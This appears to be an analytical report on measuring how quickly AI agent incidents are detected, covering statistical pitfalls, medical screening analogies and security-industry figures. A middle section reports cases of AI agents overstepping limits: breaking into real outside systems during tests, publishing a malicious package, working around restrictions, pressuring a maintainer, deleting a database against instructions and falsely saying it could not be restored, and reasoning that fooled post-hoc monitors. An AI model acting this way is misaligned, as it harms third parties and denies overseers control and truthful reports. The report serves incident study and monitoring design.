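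The company could let the monitor stop the agent automatically, which would shorten *R* but also interrupt the harmless runs it flags. If one run in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor detects 95% of those, about 1 alert in 60 will be real. Stopping the agent at every alert is then worthwhile if the harm prevented by stopping a harmful run is more than about 60 times the harm done by a needless stop. The loss of a customer database would probably be that harmful, but a badly formatted report would not.

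Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a much stricter requirement when the only aim was to save computing power. In replays of recorded coding runs, stopping agents early helped only if the monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93 within a task, far above what early monitors achieved. An operator that wants to prevent serious harm can accept a weaker signal, because a missed incident does far more damage than wasted computation.

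When an action does all its damage at once, the check has to come before the action. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that such a check took about 0.6 seconds per action and about 7% of the total task time. Lin and colleagues' monitor took 25 milliseconds. Even a slow check may be practical if the company uses it only for actions such as deleting files, sending emails and moving money. Blocking these actions could prevent a great deal of harm without improving the company's average time-to-detect, because that average may leave out blocked actions.

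## What does an average time-to-detect leave out?

An average time-to-detect leaves out blocked actions and every incident that nobody has found. Omitting undetected incidents is its worst fault, because an incident that stays hidden for months can do harm the whole time.

### How better detection can worsen the average

In one quarter, a hypothetical operator's agents cause 100 incidents:

| Severity | Incidents | Time-to-detect |
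|---|---|---|
| Minor | 95 | 2 minutes |
| Moderate | 4 | 60 minutes |
| Serious | 1 | 60 days (86,400 minutes) |

Until an auditor finds the serious incident on day 60, the operator knows of 99 incidents, with a mean time-to-detect of (95 × 2 + 4 × 60) ÷ 99 = 4.3 minutes. The discovery raises the mean to 86,830 ÷ 100 = 868 minutes. The average now looks 200 times worse, although the operator is better off because it can now stop the damage. If the auditor had never looked, the mean would have stayed at 4.3 minutes. The median, or middle value, is 2 minutes before and after the discovery, so the audit doesn't make it worse, but it doesn't reflect the serious incident either.

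This problem also distorts trends. A report on incidents that began in the last 30 days can't contain a time-to-detect longer than 30 days, so recent months tend to look better than older ones until the incidents that took longer to find are added. If the operator instead assigned each incident to the month it was found, the 60-day case would worsen the average for a month in which detection may have been excellent.

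Operators can also underestimate detection times if they delete their logs too soon. BRICKSTORM is a stealthy program that intruders use to keep their access to a network. Cases involving it went undetected for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), while companies typically keep logs for 90 days. An investigator who took the oldest surviving log entry as the start of a 393-day intrusion would understate its length by 77%.

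### Why the mean is unstable

Even if an operator found every incident, the mean would be a poor guide to small changes, because most incidents are short and a few are extremely long. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) describes this pattern in almost 10,000 public reports of software failures from 613 organisations in the VOID database. One company's quarterly average looked terrible because of a log update that took 116 hours and did not worry its staff much.

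Davidovič used simulations to test whether such a mean can show that a team has improved. By Nash's account, each simulation split a few hundred real incidents into two halves, shortened the incidents in one half, and compared the means. Nash's team repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, the half with the shortened incidents had the longer mean, and in others the improvement looked much larger than it was. Nash's later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, describes a version that cut every duration by 10%. Only one company, which had thousands of incidents, came close to a reliable result, and even its mean was sometimes wrong.

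For a rough estimate, suppose the standard deviation of the durations is twice their mean, which is plausible for data with such a long tail, and each half contains 100 incidents. A real 10% cut will then look like an increase about 35% of the time. Each half would need about 5,700 incidents to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The invented company from earlier sections learns of only 10 incidents a month, so if it compared one quarter with the next, a real 10% improvement would look like a deterioration about 42% of the time.

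Large improvements are much easier to see. With 100 incidents in each half, a 50% cut would look like an increase only about 1% of the time. The simulations are therefore strong evidence against relying on small changes in an average, but weaker evidence against using averages at all. The simulations were also of the time taken to fix outages, not to detect them. Detection times probably have a long tail too, since monitors catch many incidents within minutes and miss others for months. De Vesine and Luck argue more generally in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that averages of rare events produce "spurious insights".

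### Are longer outages worse?

Nash found no correlation between how long outages lasted and how serious they were in about 7,000 incidents for which companies had published both a duration and a severity, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. Verica, the company that started the incident database, concludes that both long and short incidents can be anything from trivial to a threat to a company's existence.

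The severity ratings in this evidence come mainly from status pages, where each company grades its own failures, and the data exclude failures that companies did not disclose. Companies are also likely to assign more engineers to severe outages, which would shorten them and could hide a real tendency for severe faults to be harder to fix.

The finding means that a manager can't infer how bad an incident was from its duration alone. Ending a particular outage sooner may still help, depending on how its harm grows over time.

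### Which incidents come to light

Researchers who study cancer screening have to allow for two biases that also affect detection metrics. *The screening mammography paradox* (Berry, 2008) illustrates one of them, lead-time bias, with a tumour that screening finds three years before it would have caused symptoms. The patient's survival, measured from diagnosis, is three years longer even if she dies on the same day she would have without screening.

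Lead time can likewise make an AI monitor look useful when it has prevented nothing. An agent might post a database password in a public log on Monday, and a thief might use it to steal the data on Friday. Without a monitor, the company would learn of the mistake on Friday. With one, it would get an alert on Tuesday, three days before the theft, and the time-to-detect would drop from four days to one. But if nobody changed the password, the thief would still steal the data.

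The bias can be large. *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* (Schumann, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2024) compared 9,329 women who learned of their breast cancer through screening with 2,334 who learned of it through symptoms. The death rate in the screening group was 23% of the rate in the symptoms group, or 36% after a correction for lead time. Also adjusting for age and the tumour's stage and grade raised it to 84%, although this adjustment removes any real benefit of catching a tumour at an earlier stage. The 84% figure ranged from 73% to 90%, depending on how long before symptoms the researchers assumed screening can detect a tumour.

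The second bias is length bias, which Berry considers more important for breast cancer. A slow-growing tumour is detectable by mammogram for longer before it causes symptoms. Screening therefore finds a disproportionate number of slow tumours, while fast ones tend to appear between screenings. In the extreme case, called overdiagnosis, screening finds a tumour that would never have killed the patient.

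Periodic audits of AI agents would have the same bias. Suppose an operator audits its agents every 30 days. Over some period, 100 incidents leave traces for 15 days and another 100 for one day. The audits will find about 50 of the first kind and 3 of the second, so about 94% of the incidents found will be ones with longer-lasting traces, although the two kinds are equally common. A continuous monitor is likely to detect conspicuous incidents more often for a similar reason. It has 40 chances to flag an agent that makes 40 strange requests, but only one chance to flag an agent that makes a single well-disguised payment.

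Cancer researchers deal with this partly by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years after the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) shows why this count of misses matters. It reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard method, with no more false alarms.

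| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (calculated from the published rates) | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the published rates) | About 82 | About 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = .41). Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the detection rate would have risen to about 78% because screening found more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms.

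An AI monitor's detection rate could rise in the same way if the monitor flagged many more minor incidents but missed as many serious ones as before. The operator can check for this by counting the misses separately and recording how bad they were. Gommers and colleagues did this for interval cancers and found 75 invasive ones in the AI group and 89 in the other. For AI agents, such a count is only a minimum. A dangerous tumour usually causes symptoms eventually, but people may never notice a wrong figure that an agent enters in a company's accounts.

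### What security firms' figures can show

Security firms have published detection times for years, and their figures illustrate several of these problems. Mandiant suggests that the rise in the median time intruders went undetected, from 11 to 14 days, reflects the number of cases involving espionage and North Korean IT workers, two categories that each had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it observed in 2025, up from 8%. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's own announcement of the report, says the rise probably reflects attackers' "growing sophistication".

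A change in the mix of cases can raise the median even if no defender gets slower. Suppose 10 of 100 intrusions last about four months and the other 90 are mostly much shorter. The median is then roughly the 50th shortest of those 90. If 20 of the 100 last four months, the median is roughly the 50th shortest of the other 80, which is a longer time. To show whether a rise came from the mix of cases or from slower defenders, Mandiant would have to report how the median changed within each type of attack.

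A short detection time can also mean that the attackers finished quickly. In 44% of ransomware cases, where criminals lock up data and demand payment, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. Dwell time in these cases ends when the attackers are ready to demand money, so a faster attack produces a shorter dwell time. An increase in such attacks could lower the median even if defenders got no better at detection.

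The evidence that faster detection saves money has a different weakness. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. Its sample was 602 organisations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Breaches identified and contained in under 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million, 31% more. A summary in the trade publication SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), attributes this gap almost entirely to speed.

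That conclusion goes too far. A breach that affects many systems will probably take longer to contain and also cost more for other reasons, such as the number of customers it affects. Part of the link is also built into the measure, because the cost of a breach includes the cost of investigating it, and long investigations are expensive. The trend over time also gives the claim little support. The average time to identify and contain a breach rose 2.5%, from a 2025 figure of 241 days (CyberScoop, 2025) to 247 days. The average cost rose 12%, so most of that increase probably has another explanation.

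Companies in IBM's survey took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach, 13 times Mandiant's median of 14 days. One reason for the gap is that a few very long cases raise the mean but not the median. The firms also study different cases. Mandiant reports on targeted attacks that it investigated, while IBM interviewed breached organisations. Both firms have something to sell, and IBM's page, for example, advertises savings of $1.93 million from extensive use of AI and automation in security. Neither sample is random, and both leave out undiscovered breaches.

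### Which alternatives repair which faults

No single replacement for the mean repairs all of its faults:

| Fault | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A few very long cases dominate the mean | Median and high percentiles | A rare serious incident may not affect them |
| Minor incidents outnumber serious ones | Separate figures for each level of severity | There may be too few serious cases for a reliable average |
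| Open cases drop out | Survival curve | It excludes incidents that nobody knows have begun |
| Missed incidents have no detection time | Count of misses that surface later, relative to exposure | Some misses never surface |
| An earlier alert adds warning time but may not reduce harm | Amount of harm, relative to exposure | Serious harm is rare, so evidence builds up slowly |
| Slow or conspicuous incidents are easier to find | Separate detection rates for each kind of incident | The operator has to know of the misses of each kind |

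A percentile is the time within which the operator detected a given share of incidents, such as 90% for the 90th percentile. Percentiles are much less sensitive to extreme cases than the mean, which is a drawback when the extreme case is what matters. In the example of 100 incidents, the 95th percentile is 2 minutes and the 99th is only 60 minutes, even after the auditor has found the incident that lasted 60 days.

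Reporting each severity level separately makes that incident obvious, because the line for serious incidents reads "one incident, 60 days". With so few cases, listing them makes more sense than averaging them. If an operator has detected all five of its serious incidents within an hour, the true share it would detect that fast could still be as low as 55% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

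The operator also needs to update an incident's severity as it develops. Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group gaining access fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An alert that looks minor may therefore be the start of a serious incident.

GitLab combines some of these repairs. It reports the median recovery time over the last 30 days, the share of incidents in its two most severe classes that staff brought under control within 30 minutes, and the number of incidents that took more than 60 minutes. But it includes only incidents with a recorded time of resolution, so one that has been going on for three weeks would not appear in any of these figures until someone resolved it. This matters little for outages that last hours but would be a serious problem for a data leak that lasts months.

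Survival curves solve the problem of open cases. Medical researchers use them because many patients are still alive when a study ends. In the data that Schumann and colleagues used, 22% of the 32,169 women had died. Averaging the time from diagnosis to death for only those who died would ignore the other 78% and greatly understate survival. A survival curve includes each living patient for as long as researchers have followed her, without guessing when she will die.

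For detection, "survival" means that an incident remains undetected. Say a company plants ten harmless test errors in its agents' work on different days. By the end of the month, its monitor has detected five errors after one day, one after 3 days and one after 10 days. It has not detected the other three, which the company planted 2, 8 and 20 days ago. The mean time-to-detect for the seven detected errors is 2.6 days. The standard method for drawing a survival curve, called Kaplan–Meier, uses all ten:

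share still undetected after *t* days = the product of (1 − *d* ÷ *n*) over every day up to *t* with a detection

Here *d* is the number of errors detected on that day, and *n* is the number still undetected and under observation just before that day.

| Days after planting | Still under observation (*n*) | Detected (*d*) | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 50% × 3/4 = 37.5% |
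| 10 | 2 | 1 | 37.5% × 1/2 = 19% |

The number under observation drops from 5 to 4 before day 3 because the company planted one of the open errors only two days ago. That error counts as undetected for two days and then leaves the calculation. With ten errors the estimate is rough, but it suggests that about a fifth of such errors would remain undetected after 10 days, which the mean of 2.6 days does not show.

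The same method can handle real incidents that the monitor missed but people found. If a customer reports an error on day 9, it counts as undetected by the monitor until then. The method can also handle logs that are kept for only 90 days, by recording an intrusion that began before the oldest entry as lasting "at least 90 days".

But a survival curve can include an open case only if the operator knows that it exists. Test errors planted by the company and patients with a diagnosis meet this condition, but undiscovered incidents do not. On day 59 of the example with 100 incidents, the operator's survival curve would therefore have contained 99 detected incidents and no open ones.

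## What do recorded AI agent incidents show about detection and severity?

Some incidents involving AI agents have gone undetected for months. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three outside organisations during tests. The earliest cases were in April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it was able to reach had noticed the break-ins at the time.

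### Seven incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these break-ins. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

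In a follow-up that September, Anthropic added a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which its first search had missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident during tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. *Incident Report* says AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

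Two other cases happened outside security exercises. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to stop making changes. The agent told him the records could not be restored, but he restored them. A year later, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on one page the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

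Unknown cells in this table are empty:

| Incident | Onset | Detection | Containment | Harm | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database | July 2025 | | | Loss of a customer's live business records | Yes |
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | | Unauthorised access | |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | April to July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | | Theft of credentials and user data, deletion of records | Not the theft of data |
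| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | April to July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | PyPI removed the package after about an hour | 15 systems ran it; theft of a security company's credentials | |
| Research model breaks into an application | April to July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | The model stopped by itself | Unauthorised access | |
| Mythos 5 attacks a software project in AISI's tests | | 28 July 2026 | About an hour after discovery | None, according to AISI | |
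| Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | | Almost none | Yes |

### Delay and severity

These cases show that an incident that takes a long time to detect is not necessarily severe. The January break-in stayed hidden the longest, for six to eight months, but Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no worse than the other three. The Philadelphia police did not learn of the false tip for 81 days, but it did almost no harm in that time because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached them. The Replit agent, by contrast, did its damage immediately, by deleting the database.

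Seven cases are far too few to estimate how detection delay and severity are related, and at most five of them have a known or roughly known time-to-detect. With five cases, the relationship would be statistically significant only if the ranking by delay matched the ranking by severity exactly.

The delays are also a poor measure of how hard each incident was to detect. Anthropic found three of the break-ins on the same day because it had started looking the day before. It started looking because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI had disclosed this a month later, each of the three delays might well have been a month longer.

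The cases are also not independent. All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, where internet access was supposed to be blocked. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, so the cases are a poor guide to how often customers' agents break into systems.

In the break-ins, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The agent could do nothing more once a run had ended, so finding the incident after 30 days instead of 90 would not have changed what the agent did. It could still have helped the victims replace stolen passwords and fix security gaps sooner. Detection within the first few hours could have prevented much more harm. If the 15 systems installed the malicious package at an even rate over the hour, removing it after ten minutes would have reduced the number to two or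 three.

In the PyPI case, PyPI's security software limited the damage by automatically removing the package long before Anthropic knew it existed. An operator's time-to-detect does not reflect whether this kind of third-party protection is in place.

The recorded severity changed too. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to the September account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything was simulated. After re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real.

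Anthropic rated the impact of the Opus 4.7 attack as the most serious of the three incidents it found in July, but it was most concerned about the behaviour of Mythos 5. A severity scale based only on harm would therefore rank these two incidents in the opposite order from one based on what the agent was willing to do.

Anthropic later tested whether newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that block actions live reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact caught two of the three incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic found the most alarming. They accepted the model's faulty argument that its surroundings were simulated, the same argument that had overcome the model's own restraint. A detection rate of two in three would not show how serious the missed incident was or why it was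 missed.

### The same behaviour with different permissions

Minor incidents with AI agents may predict disasters better than minor injuries at a refinery do, because the same behaviour can cause trivial or serious harm depending on what the agent has permission to do.

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorts them into four groups:

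- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic considered all of these much less severe than the break-ins and said their real-world impact was minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

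It calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Mythos 5 did something similar before it published the malicious package. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. A model that shortens a link to get past a limit also works around an obstacle, but it can do much less damage. The false tip is less similar, since no restriction seems to have blocked the model.

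Consider the invented company's agent again. It needs approval to merge more than 50 records at once, so it splits a batch of 80 into two batches of 40. Nothing bad happens. If the agent also runs payroll, where payments above $10,000 need approval, the same habit could lead it to split a fraudulent payment of $16,000 into two. The number of serious incidents to expect is:

expected serious incidents = *N* × *w* × *b*

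Here *N* is the number of obstacles the agent meets where a workaround could do serious harm, *w* is the share of those obstacles it works around, and *b* is the share of workarounds that no barrier stops. Suppose the agent worked around 20 of the 400 obstacles it met while merging records last month, or 5%. If it works around the same share in payroll, where it meets 10 obstacles a month and barriers stop 90% of workarounds, the company can expect 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 serious incidents a month, or one every 20 months.

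This calculation assumes that the 5% rate for merging records also applies to payroll. If the agent is more careful with money and the payroll rate is only 0.5%, the estimate becomes one incident in almost 17 years. So how well minor workarounds predict serious incidents depends on how similarly an agent behaves when the stakes are low and when they are high.

#### Evidence that the behaviour carries over

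Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour before the break-ins and described them in the reports it publishes with each model. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 generated reasons to fix prices and did so, after earlier labelling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Anthropic concluded that the break-ins were more severe cases of known problems.

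Mythos 5 also attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, in tests run by two different organisations. The PyPI package reached 15 systems, while the malicious code in AISI's tests did no harm. A safety record that counted only harm would leave out the attack in AISI's tests, although both attacks are evidence of much the same tendency.

This tendency appears to differ between models. Ten of AISI's 122 runs across several models included unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the two organisations counted in the same way, the other models accounted for one, in 79 runs. If every model had been equally prone to such actions, Mythos 5 would account for nine or more of the ten about one time in 3,000.

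Chance also affects how bad an incident becomes. The research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from different points in the incident, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. The recorded incident was therefore milder than the model's usual behaviour in that situation.

#### Evidence against relying on it

The milder cases did not lead Anthropic to expect the serious ones, and it says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Milder cases do little to help predict serious ones if nobody can tell which will become serious in which setting.

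It is also easy to find a precursor after a disaster, because companies record so many kinds of minor misbehaviour that some will resemble whatever went wrong. A fair test would also count the minor cases that did not precede anything serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions some candidates from recent internal tests, in which models exploited various faults in their test environments, but none of these led to a break-in outside.

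Opus 4.7 also went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so an agent that ignores a limit on merging records might still respect one on payroll. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in simulated versions of AISI's test, even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. The simulation may have affected the models' behaviour, but the paper recommends treating such results as important evidence anyway.

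Finally, operators replace models much more often than refineries replace pipes, so a year of minor incidents with one model could greatly overstate or understate the danger from its successor. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

On balance, the comparison with workplace falls is too pessimistic for incidents in which an agent knowingly gets around a limit. Those seem closer to the roof falls and gas explosions that predicted deaths in US mines. The comparison with workplace falls better fits ordinary mistakes, such as a badly formatted report, which are weak evidence of whether an agent would get around a payment limit. This judgement is based on a few well-documented cases, none of them from a study that counted minor workarounds first and serious incidents afterwards.

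Even if workarounds turn out to be good precursors, the useful figure would be their frequency, not how quickly someone notices them. The formula above does not include time-to-detect for split batches of customer records, though this metric could offer a hint about *b* if the same monitor also watches payroll and can stop a payment in time.

### Why incident databases cannot settle the question

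Public databases of AI incidents are a possible source of the missing evidence. The largest study of their accuracy for this purpose, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. The study compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news coverage and contained 1,200 incidents of all kinds in October 2025.

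The two records barely agreed. The database listed between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state's listed up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3. Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

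This comparison covers all collisions, most of which are probably minor. Journalists are more likely to cover a fatal collision than a minor one, so the database may track serious accidents better than the low correlation suggests. That would not help to test precursors, because the test requires a good count of both minor and serious events.

Reporting delays can also make incidents appear in the wrong order. Self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, though a few very late reports may have raised that average considerably. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day. These figures measure time to publication, not time to detection. When delays differ this much between kinds of incident, a minor incident might seem to have come after the serious one it preceded, because journalists found it later.

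The databases also lack a measure of exposure. Abraham and colleagues could divide incidents by miles driven because California collects mileage. The number of incidents was almost flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though that fall could be due to chance (p = .27). Nobody publishes an equivalent of miles driven for AI agents.

Even a count of agent runs would be a poor denominator, because runs differ in how often an agent meets an obstacle and has a harmful way around it. A useful denominator would count those opportunities, which are *N* in the formula. In its July search, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs where Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 5, almost 5,000 times as often. The two counts cover different models and different behaviour, but much of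 the gap probably comes from differences in opportunity. AISI repeated a single challenge with internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs may never have given the model a reason to leave the exercise.

Because the AI Incident Database depends on media reports, it also over-represents events that make a good story. Newspapers covered a false murder tip, for example, although it did almost no harm. An agent that uses a link shortener to get around a tool's limit is unlikely to make the news unless its developer publishes the case. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike established high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses.

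Without logs, investigators also cannot tell whether two incidents had the same cause. In one case in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody has identified its operator or the model behind it. The attack looks like a milder version of what Mythos 5 later did in AISI's tests, but investigators cannot check whether the same model or the same kind of reasoning was involved.

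Anthropic could investigate the break-ins because it had stored the transcripts, which are full records of what each agent wrote and did. Its first search still missed the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known break-ins again and no others as severe. Few operators could afford a search on that scale, and many would have deleted the records by then.

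### Waiting for confirmed harm

If minor workarounds can be precursors, an operator or regulator needs a rule for deciding which ones deserve attention before anyone gets hurt. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for when an incident should go to a higher authority and applied them to ten real incidents. For each incident, they checked what evidence would have been available at different times and whether it would have triggered an escalation.

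Their criteria allowed three possible results. "Escalate" means an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means others should at least hear about it, and "discard" means no international response is needed. Five incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard".

Gomez and colleagues argue that rules that apply only after harm is confirmed will miss some of the most dangerous events. For example, a developer may detect the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but never see what the thief does with them, because any harm happens on somebody else's computers. The people who could observe that harm may not know about the theft. California's SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury.

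They recommend escalating before harm is confirmed if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. Under their criteria, a few events always qualify, such as a developer losing control of a model or a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The precedent is in public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

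Two other criteria cover less extreme events. Under one, incidents that share a root cause are grouped, so many small ones can count as a large one. The other applies to near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere. For example, researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but the potential harm at 4 or 5. The incident qualified as an "alert" under the near-miss criterion, but would have been treated as fairly minor under a rule based on confirmed harm.

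The researchers' argument is convincing for events such as the theft of model weights, where the developer may have no way to confirm harm. But they did not compare how long different rules would take to detect an incident, so the study does not show how much later a rule based on confirmed harm would detect one. Few of the ten incidents involved agents, and the researchers rated their severity themselves. Some of these ratings are hard to reconcile. A cluster of sexualised deepfakes and a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users both passed a test that requires a severity of at least 4, although neither reached 4 in any single category of harm.

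The ten incidents also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise, because Gomez and colleagues chose cases that were already notable. The false tip, the link shorteners and AISI's failed supply-chain attack would all fall below a threshold of severe confirmed harm. A rule that escalated every workaround would catch AISI's case, but it would also escalate every shortened link. The agent's permissions offer a way to distinguish these cases. An agent that gets around a limit while it can publish software or move money deserves to be escalated even if no harm results.

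## What evidence would validate a detection metric?

The recorded incidents can't settle whether a good detection metric means that serious harm is unlikely, because there are too few of them and nobody collected them for that purpose. A study designed to answer the question would put the metric through four tests, in this order:

| Test | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable measurement | Do two people working from the same logs get the same figure? | They start the clock at different steps |
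| Causal path | Could a better figure reduce serious harm? | The worst harm happens in one step, before any alert |
| Prediction | Do operators with better figures have less serious harm later? | Fast and slow operators have equally many disasters |
| Added prediction | Does the figure improve a forecast based on exposure and permissions? | Slow operators have more disasters, but only because more of their agents can move money |

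Validation starts with evidence that the metric is reliable, because a weak link between an unreliable metric and later harm may only mean that detection was timed carelessly. The next step is evidence of a causal path between detection and harm. A metric can forecast harm without one, as in the earlier example of understaffing, but the forecast would stop working once operators bought faster alarms instead of hiring people.

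Researchers who study measurement sort evidence that a metric is valid into several kinds, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies these to tests of AI agents. Content validity means that a measure covers everything it is supposed to cover. An average time-to-detect made up almost entirely of merging errors lacks it. Criterion validity means that the measure agrees with an outcome people care about, and it is called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. Construct validity means that the measure captures what it is named after. A measure of detection should therefore correlate with other measures of detection, but not with unrelated quantities such as the number of customers.

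A result also needs external validity, meaning it holds in other settings, such as at another operator or with the next model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) used several of these kinds of validity to judge existing tests, but left out criterion validity because there is no established measure of loss of control to compare them with. Operators worried about more ordinary serious harm can check criterion validity more easily, because an auditor can count stolen money, leaked records and deleted files.

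A metric can do well on some criteria and badly on others. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, rate the recordable injury rate as objective and clear, despite its poor record as a predictor. Time-to-detect could easily be objective and clear but a poor predictor too.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose two engineers each label the same 100 incidents as serious or minor. They agree on 94, which sounds excellent. But each of them labelled only 5 incidents as serious, and they agreed on only 2 of those. If both had handed out their 5 labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5% of the incidents, because nearly all of them are minor. A standard correction, called Cohen's kappa, removes this chance agreement:

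kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Caban proposes minimums of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. These minimums are for a related measure, which is also 0.37 here. The engineers' agreement is therefore far too low to support a statistic about serious incidents.

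In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure for agreement between raters. Caban picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share among all such papers could be lower. Good agreement is not enough to validate a metric, because two engineers who read the same incomplete log may agree on the wrong severity.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

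Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements taken in place of a rarer or slower outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for stroke. Time-to-detect has much the same role when guidelines, including those of Sidhu and colleagues, advise operators to design their monitoring to minimise its mean.

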